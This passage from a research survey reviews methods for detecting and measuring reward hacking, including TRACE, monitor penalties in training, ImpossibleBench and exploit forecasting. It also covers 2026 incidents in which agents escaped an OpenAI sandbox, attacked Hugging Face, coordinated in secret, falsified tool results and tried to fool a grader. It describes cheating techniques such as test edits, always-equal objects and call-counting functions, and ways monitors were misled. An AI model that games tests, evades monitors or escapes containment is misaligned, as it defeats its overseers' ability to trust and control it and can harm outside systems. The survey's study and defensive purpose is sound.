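*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes TRACE, a method that looks for a side effect of cheating and ignores the agent's stated reasons. A laboratory can similarly test whether a microbe survives a drug without identifying the gene responsible. TRACE is based on the assumption that cheating is easier than solving the task, so a model that cheats should be able to earn the reward early in its reasoning, even if it goes on to write a long and plausible solution.

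To compute a TRACE score, a developer cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30%, and makes the model answer immediately each time. On mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers at each point and plotted the share that earned the reward against the amount of reasoning. The score is the area under this curve and ranges from 0 to 1.

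Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Share of reasoning the model keeps | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution: average reward | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Exploit: average reward | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |

The developer sets a threshold at the model's average score before reinforcement learning, assuming that the model doesn't cheat yet, and treats later attempts that score higher as suspected hacks. The scores come from the same imperfect reward used in training, so the developer needs neither a description of the exploit nor a better measure of success.

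Wang and colleagues planted flaws in mathematics and coding tasks. In one version of the mathematics tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and in another, the verifier accepted any negative number. In the coding tasks, either the prompt contained a solution or the verifier accepted any program with the keyword "else". They trained Qwen2.5 models until the models exploited these flaws, and compared TRACE with much larger judges that read the same reasoning.

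The reported results are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flags that are right) and recall R (the share of hacks caught) as 2PR/(P + R). For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter judge levelled off at about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter judge scored below 0.1. TRACE also rose above 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter or half of the training tasks had a flaw.

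TRACE scores can also help a developer find the flaw. Wang and colleagues split a model's attempts into two clusters by score and asked a language model how they differed. It correctly identified the problem numbers that gave away the answers. The developer could thus go from a general suspicion to a specific exploit, although the planted flaw was much simpler than many real ones.

The assumption that cheating is easier than solving the task honestly fits exploits such as copying an answer from the prompt, but it is less plausible for an exploit that takes as much work as an honest solution. When the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, models took longer to learn the exploit. The judges that read the reasoning caught these more complicated exploits better than the simple ones, because the model had to write out the calculation. The two methods may therefore work well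 together.

TRACE would probably miss many of the attempts that Gui observed, in which agents looked for a leaked answer only after an honest attempt had stalled. Such an agent can't earn the reward early, because it hasn't yet found the answer. Cutting off its reasoning would also prevent it from running the commands that the exploit requires. TRACE's experiments used single answers, so they don't show how well the method would work in long sessions with tools.

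The monitor also fails if the model writes no reasoning, as happened with the smallest model in one of the coding experiments. If the original model already cheats, its average score sets the threshold too high, and the monitor can miss cheating. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold using problems known to be free of flaws. Honest work can also look suspicious if a model keeps reasoning after it has found the answer.

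### When training makes the reasoning less useful

A faulty reward can make hacks harder for a judge to detect even if no monitor is used in training. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to earn the reward while continuing to reason in writing about the task as stated. A judge that read this reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average.

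The researchers then tried to work out from the training records what was being rewarded. They collected attempts that had received different rewards and had a language model propose descriptions of what earned points. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward and added it to the prompts during training. The real basis of the reward then appeared more often in the models' reasoning, which improved the judges' results by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

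Nobody had to know the exploit or the true reward in advance. The method makes cheating easier to see but doesn't stop it, so a developer would still have to act on what the judge found. The faulty rewards in this experiment applied to every task in a set. An exploit that works in only one of a thousand environments would be harder to infer, because few of the records would show it.

### Using a monitor's verdict as a reward

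A developer who detects cheating during training can repair the environment, discard the attempt or penalise it. A penalty avoids the work of repairing the environment, but it makes the monitor part of the score that the model is learning to raise. Models can adapt to monitors that affect their reward, so a monitor that is highly accurate before training may stop working.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report good results in *HACKTRACE* when a monitor has many examples to learn from. They collected 173,561 coding sessions by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and labelled those in which it tampered with tests, hard-coded answers or took similar shortcuts. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. Combined with simple features of the finished files, the probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on programming problems it hadn't seen.

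The labels covered all attempts to cheat, successful or not. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising all attempts, while those trained on every attempt had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher. Failed attempts may look like the honest failures that the first group was trained not to flag.

Jiang and colleagues then used probes of this kind to penalise cheating during reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. With a strong penalty, 1% to 5% were. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the model hadn't simply stopped passing.

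Whether the penalty reduced cheating depended on its size. A passing solution earned one point, and the researchers subtracted the monitor's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a chosen weight. With a weight of 0.5, a cheat that the monitor detected with certainty still earned 0.5 points, while an honest failure earned about zero, and the share of cheats stayed at 81%. With a weight of 2, the same cheat lost a point overall, and the share fell to about 3%.

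A detector based on word frequencies did much worse as a penalty, even though it had looked accurate beforehand. By step 240, cheats again made up 46% of the passing solutions in training. The probe still flagged 96% of the cheats that this detector missed.

These results concern known classes of exploit. The researchers tested the probe on new problems, but the shortcuts were of the same kinds it was trained on, and the prompts encouraged the model to pass "by any means necessary". *RH-Detect* (2026) takes a step towards a broader test by combining eleven public datasets, so that researchers can train a detector on some sources and test it on others.

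### General-purpose monitors in training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared general-purpose monitors with one built from examples of the actual exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that ran the tests. In the medical chat environment, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the biography-writing environment, it could earn points for detail by making up facts.

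The first general-purpose monitor was a probe trained on related data from outside the environment. The second was a judge, Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described the environment and reward hacking in general but not the specific flaw. In the coding environment, the model still learned to cheat in most runs despite penalties from either monitor. Its honest performance improved only slightly after training with the judge and fell slightly after training with the probe.

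A third monitor did much better. The researchers trained a probe on examples of the exploit from three runs without a monitor. When they repeated those runs with the probe, the model never learned to cheat. The probe also suppressed cheating in runs with new seeds, though less robustly. To build such a probe, a developer must first let a model find the exploit and then recognise it in the records.

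#### Why random errors do less harm

Accuracy alone didn't explain the difference. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The simulated monitors' errors had no pattern, so the model couldn't learn which cheats would go unnoticed.

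Such a monitor can make honest work earn more than cheating even if it misses some cheats. Under the coding rewards, a program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. Suppose that a flag deducts 3 points and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of both cheats and honest attempts. A cheat then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. If honest attempts pass the tests 35% of the time, they earn an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, including the deduction for the 10% flagged by mistake.

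More generally, if honest attempts succeed with probability s and the monitor is right with probability a, honest work pays better when

a > 1 − s/2.

The monitor must be right more than 90% of the time if the model solves 20% of the problems, but only about 76% of the time if the model solves 49%. These thresholds apply only while the monitor's errors stay random, which a developer can't assume for a real probe or judge.

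Starting with easier problems may make a model less likely to learn to cheat. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of coding problems, on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all runs on the hardest set but in only 60% of runs on the easiest, and in those it learned about 70 steps later on average. Because these runs had no monitor, the difference suggests that honest success itself helps, by giving training more correct solutions to reinforce. Starting with easier problems requires no knowledge of the exploit, but developers eventually want models to learn hard problems too.

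#### Better design

Cheating still raises a model's expected reward if the penalty is too small or the monitor flags too few attempts. But training can fail if the monitor's score makes up most of the reward. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of the runs ended with a model that gave almost no correct answers.

The four judges that Wong and colleagues tried had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less of it during training. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, and 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B as the judge.

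The researchers applied these lessons to the other two environments. They used easier problems, chose a stronger judge, and lowered the threshold so that the monitors flagged more attempts. When the probe flagged an attempt, they left the attempt out of training instead of penalising it. The table shows the change in the rate of reward hacking compared with training without a monitor.

| Environment and monitor | Original design | Better design |
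|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical chat, both monitors reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the flaw, with little or no loss of performance. The best judge did the same for made-up facts in the biographies. The probe did poorly there because it caught only about 30% of the bad examples that appeared as the model learned to cheat, compared with 68% of those in its training data.

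These results are encouraging for general-purpose judges, since the same kind of monitor went from useless to highly effective. But the judges weren't completely independent of the exploit. The researchers used data from the environments to set the judges' thresholds, because they found it hard to set them accurately without it. They also knew each exploit, so they could count how often the model used it and see which designs worked. A developer who doesn't know the exploit would have to choose a threshold and a penalty without that count.

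## Can a test measure the tendency to cheat without knowing the method?

Wong and colleagues could count how often their models cheated because they knew each exploit in advance. A developer who expects cheating but can't say what form it will take needs another way to measure it. Asking the model doesn't work well. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them but used them on METR's tasks. A better option is to set tasks that no honest solution can pass, so that any pass means the model cheated, whatever method it used.

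### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts such tasks from two coding benchmarks, using 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model altered the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces a single expected value, so a test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires it to equal 5. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

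The agent can read and edit the tests, and gets up to ten submissions with feedback on what failed. Its instructions tell it to follow the written description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicts the description. An agent that obeys will never pass, so an agent's pass rate is its cheating rate. To make sure the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the researchers ran the original fix and an empty change against the new tests, and removed any task where either passed.

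Agents passed in several ways that the researchers didn't have to predict. Some edited the tests or special-cased them. GPT-5 wrote a class that compared as equal to any string, which satisfied two tests that required different strings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls so that it could return a different answer the second time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the other three methods more than 14% of the time. A detector that checked only for edited tests would therefore have missed over 40% of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

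GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, where it worked without tools, it cheated on only 2.9%. Its rate also varied with the instructions, from 92% with the loosest to 1% with the strictest on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. Some of that difference may reflect a misunderstanding, since the loosest instructions asked the agent to pass all the tests, and an agent could reasonably conclude that the tests took priority.

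Strict instructions don't always reduce cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a METR table in which a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended. All the rates in the table are multiples of 5%, so they may come from as few as 20 runs each, and the increase could be chance. A cheating rate therefore describes a model with particular instructions and tools, and a developer who changes either should measure it again.

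ImpossibleBench can also compare defences that don't target a particular exploit. When agents could end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance, but agents could still special-case the tests or return objects that compare as equal to anything.

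Every pass on the benchmark is a cheat, so it provides reliable labels for testing monitors, which is why the Hodoscope researchers used it. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, caught only 57% to 65% of the cheats on SWE-bench tasks. In one case it missed, the agent had to stop a database tool from using outdated option names, but an altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent satisfied the test and justified this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

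### What impossible tasks leave out

ImpossibleBench covers any method of passing a wrong test, but some exploits don't involve doing so. An agent that copied the published fix from the repository's history would fail every valid SWE-bench task in the benchmark, because the researchers kept only tasks on which that fix fails. So the benchmark measures a tendency to game the grader, but would count a model as honest if it cheated only by looking up answers.

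A test built on impossible tasks also can't show how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists. The difference may be large. In the *EvilGenie* experiment, Codex hard-coded answers far more often on the ambiguous problems than on the others. Difficulty may also have opposite effects on cheating in the two situations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found more exploits on harder versions of solvable tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easy. They suggest that an agent has to understand the code even to cheat. If so, added difficulty makes cheating harder on both kinds of task, but on solvable tasks it also makes honest work less likely to succeed.

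A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The strict instructions tell it to look for contradictory tests, and a model that finds one might guess that someone is checking its honesty. METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning substantially about the evaluation environment. ImpossibleBench has been public since October 2025, so developers could also train their models to behave well on such tasks without changing the models' behaviour elsewhere.

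Some of the altered tests don't work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study how training affects a model's character, leaves out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration broke the test file, in some cases so that it no longer compiles. The original quality check wouldn't have caught these, since the published fix fails a broken test just as it fails an impossible one. If the same tasks were broken in the original experiment, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks that worked could have been anywhere from 43% to 67%, depending on how many of its passes were on broken ones.

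Anthropic tests newer models on its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them when the prompt didn't discourage cheating and 20.0% when it did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates aren't comparable with ImpossibleBench's because the problems are different, but models were still cheating on such tasks in 2026.

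### Learning some exploits and using others

Impossible tasks measure cheating without a list of exploits, but a tester who has a list could use it to check whether a model's tendency to use one exploit carries over to others. If it does, the model's behaviour on known exploits is some evidence of how it would behave with unknown ones.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the open-source research group EleutherAI, tests for cheating with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has a verifier with a planted flaw, and a secure verifier checks the same solutions. A program that passes the flawed verifier but fails the secure one counts as a hack. Unlike ImpossibleBench, this method works on problems that have an honest solution, but it requires a verifier the tester trusts. It can also count an honest program with a bug as a hack if the flawed verifier misses the bug.

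The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to find exploits, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the verifier in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. GPT-OSS seems to have learned a general tendency to cheat, while Qwen learned something closer to a skill that it used on request.

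A test on known exploits may therefore be more informative about one family of models than another, and a tester can't tell which without trying held-out exploits. But the held-out exploits here were fairly easy to predict from the others, because they came from the same collection of programming problems and every problem contained a hint from which the model could in principle work out the flaw. An exploit that the model had to find without a hint would be a harder test of whether the tendency to cheat carries over.

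### Forecasting which exploits will emerge

EleutherAI's second study tried to predict which exploits a model would learn before it used them often enough for anyone to notice. The simplest way to measure a rare exploit is to run the model many times, but if the model uses it once in a million attempts, this takes millions of runs. The researchers instead used importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Their version has four steps:

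1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, called the donor, to answer questions with exploits, using examples that contain no reasoning.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers, and keep the opening words of reasoning that ended in an exploit.
3. Start the original model's reasoning with those words, let it finish, and record whether it uses the exploit.
4. Weight each success by how much less likely the original model was than the donor to write that opening.

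If p(y) is the probability that the original model writes opening y, q(y) is the probability that the donor writes it, and E is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of

E × p(y)/q(y)

over the sampled openings. Suppose the donor writes each opening once in a hundred attempts and the original model once in a million. Each weight is then 0.0001. If half the openings lead to an exploit, the estimated rate is 0.00005, or one in 20,000, and a few dozen runs might be enough to find it.

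The estimates were poor early in training, when they would have been most useful. At the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), the estimated rate was about three in a billion, but the true rate was about three in 10,000. The donor's openings usually discussed cheating, whereas most early exploits looked accidental, and deliberate cheating became common only later. Of 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 62.5% came from reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass".

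The trend in the estimates was much more informative. The researchers measured how fast the estimate for each exploit type rose over the first few checkpoints, and used this to predict whether the model would eventually use that type in more than 10% of attempts. Of the 16 cases, the six in which the exploit emerged all ranked above the ten in which it didn't. With openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the donor, the ranking was little better than chance.

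EleutherAI warns that this task was probably much easier than a real one. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control training that didn't teach exploits, so most of the ranking only required distinguishing a model trained to cheat from one that wasn't. Among the exploit-trained model's cases, six exploits emerged and two didn't. A random ranking would place all six above the other two once in 28 tries, so a perfect ranking is only weak evidence that the method can tell exploits apart. The main experiment also used fine-tuning on examples, and no one has yet shown that the trend predicts what a model will discover through reinforcement learning.

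The method can predict that a specific exploit will emerge, rather than just that some exploit will, but only if that exploit is already on the developer's list. The developer needs working examples of each exploit to train the donor, and could usually use those examples to repair the flaws directly. The forecast would still help if there were too many flaws to repair at once, or if a repair would also reject honest work, as some repairs did in the hacker-fixer experiment. The method can't predict an exploit that nobody has thought of, and EleutherAI acknowledges that a model may find exploits outside the monitored set.

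The forecast might still be useful as a general warning. If the estimates for several known exploits rise together, the model may be growing more willing to cheat, and the developer could look more closely at its other behaviour. This depends on the tendency to cheat carrying over from one exploit to another, which seems to happen in GPT-OSS but much less in Qwen.

### What a low rate says about other exploits

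In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes one for reward hacking. The company funds its public evaluations itself but also does private work for AI developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's own announcement names slightly different model versions and gives the lowest rate as 0.7%, so the exact order at the top is uncertain.

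Someone choosing between these models has good reason to prefer one with a low rate, but the benchmark has only 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8% is less than one in 25, so it is presumably an average over repeated attempts. Repeating a scenario gives a more precise rate for that scenario but no information about other scenarios.

Suppose a model never cheated in any of the 25, however often the testers repeated them. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations that the model will meet, the testers could be 95% confident only that it cheats in fewer than about 11% of those situations, since

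1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11.

Someone has to think of each real scenario, so the scenarios aren't a random sample. They can't include an exploit that nobody has imagined, so even the 11% limit doesn't apply to such an exploit.

Results from other tests suggest that cheating rates depend heavily on the scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 37.5% to 45.0% of Anthropic's impossible problems, but Rogero cites a METR report in which the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at early versions of another set of tasks. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of cheating in work ranging from mathematical research to visual tasks, concludes that frontier models still have a high propensity to cheat.

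Environments can look safer than they are for much the same reason. Wang and colleagues used an automated auditor to break ten benchmarks, then had a coding agent patch each one. The original exploits almost always failed after that. But when the auditor searched again, the share of tasks it could hack had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those that remained highly vulnerable, though both would have looked nearly secure if only the known exploits had been retested.

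Further rounds of patching brought the share below 10% on each of the four better-designed benchmarks. WebArena and OSWorld, two of the four, reached zero within three rounds, at least against this auditor. The other benchmarks had design faults that patches didn't fix, such as running the agent and the verifier in the same process. A low rate after a fresh search is therefore better evidence of security than a low rate on old exploits.

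### Reporting a score when some of it is cheating

A tester who expects cheating has to decide what a model's ordinary scores mean, and in the worst case they mean nothing. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier study by the same team at the University of California, Berkeley. The team's exploit agent scored 100% on five of eight popular benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth, without solving any task. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

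These figures measure how much of each score is open to cheating, not how often ordinary models cheat. A tester needs to know both, because a benchmark with serious flaws can still give a fairly accurate score if the model rarely cheats, and even a model that cheats readily may gain little on a benchmark with few flaws.

In June 2026, METR was measuring the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

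METR didn't need a list of exploits to recognise these cases. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. But the estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
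| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three ways of scoring cheats can mislead. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. An undetected cheat counts as a success under all three, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

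The choice also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.6's result, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of human work. METR published all three figures but said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

METR could still reach a conclusion about safety. It judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models. METR didn't need to know every exploit to make that judgement, but it relied on evidence from outside the test, some of which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

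METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A very low cheating rate could thus come from an honest model or from one that cheats in ways the test doesn't detect. METR says ordinary testing before release can't distinguish the two, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

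## What did the sandbox incidents of 2026 show?

If testing can't establish that a model is honest, a developer can still limit what a dishonest model can reach. A sandbox suits a developer who has only a class-level prediction, because it is meant to contain the agent whatever the agent tries. But sandboxes are software and can be exploited too, so the developer has to worry about flaws in the sandbox as well as in the task. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how serious sandbox flaws can be.

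### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a specified security flaw. The agent proves its success by retrieving secret text called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents had no direct internet access but could install software through a shared internal service. Agents still reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

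Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

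The number of agents matters because a sandbox has to hold against every one of them. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands in these experiments. Suppose that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. With 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

If the agents can also share what they find, one agent's success may let many others escape. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

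### The warnings

OpenAI had the class-level prediction. It had designed the sandbox's network controls to prevent unauthorised connections to the outside, and it knew that models often cheat by looking up answers online. It also had increasingly specific warnings from its own systems:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training, partly with the help of shared messages | A team noticed some of this activity |
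| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during ExploitGym | An alert went off, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software service, which they had taken control of | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they had found |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | None at the time |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | None at the time |
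| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert went off, and staff began to stop ExploitGym |

The repairs of early July mostly targeted particular exploits. They blocked the first few attempts to get out, but an agent reached the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Yudkowsky's argument about unblocked strategies predicts this pattern.

OpenAI's general-purpose security alerts did better than its patches. On 27 June, suspicious network activity triggered an alert without anyone having to predict which exploit would cause that activity. Responders traced it to the right evaluation and saw that agents were exchanging messages, but they let the run continue. Even after the outage in July, incident-response leaders didn't realise how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the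 company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Detection of the attack itself was slow. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert of 19 July came eleven days after the agents reached the internet and concerned a different set of actions. On 20 July, nine days after the first breach, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

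OpenAI's defences didn't end the attack either. Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues disagree, having found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

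Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held off submitting the flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had got them. They began looking for a way to fool this scorer, and hoped that records on Hugging Face would give them clues. OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

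This account is more detailed than OpenAI's, and it explains why agents attacked even when they already had the flags or believed their tasks were impossible. It rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. However, the researchers had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They describe these copies as often unreliable, and the same model took part in the attack. The agents may also have had both motives. The search for a way into Hugging Face began when one agent wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, and agents later downloaded private benchmark files.

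The difference between the two accounts matters to a defender who plans by class of exploit. OpenAI puts the attack in the class of leaked answers, while Wijk and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to game the grader. If Wijk and colleagues are right, removing every published solution from Hugging Face might not have prevented the attack. A sandbox has the advantage that, if the model can't break out of it, the defender doesn't need to know the motive.

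Both accounts agree that impossible tasks contributed. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

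(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, and agents also had more time to misbehave on hard ones. But the general prediction that agents cheat more when they can't succeed honestly was available beforehand. Acting on it would have required screening the tasks, but not foreseeing the attack.

### The defences that were switched off

OpenAI ran the evaluation without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research workloads such as this one.

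OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also tested "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. It found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. In a new evaluation, the instructions and tools that accompany OpenAI's public products cut attacks on out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100.

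These are OpenAI's own figures, and some are preliminary. The tests were built after the incident, so they resemble tests on a known exploit more than tests on a held-out one. Even a perfectly accurate classifier that blocked hacking would have blocked much of the honest work on ExploitGym, so OpenAI couldn't have used one and still measured what it wanted to.

A monitor also needs trustworthy records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool results that agents had falsified, all apparently in small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records, but they leave some doubt about how far a developer can rely on a log of an agent's actions. The agents didn't seem to try to disguise their written reasoning, in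 which they openly discussed the deception.

### When the door was already open

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents that the company disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but an outside partner's environment allowed it by mistake, so the models didn't need to break out. Anthropic says it had been relying largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

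The incidents had gone unnoticed for months. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which the model had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among the missed transcripts. According to Anthropic's later assessment of the four cases, a wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

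Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated, but it has since revised this view. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed. When researchers reran parts of the session with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised its targets were real, but in most reruns it continued.

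Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. The new monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. The monitor in ImpossibleBench that accepted an agent's excuse about backward compatibility made a similar mistake.

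Testing before release hadn't warned Anthropic either. The company knew that its models could be reckless and reason in a biased way, but it had never tested them on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that limited internal use of another model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI then paused access and built new tests.

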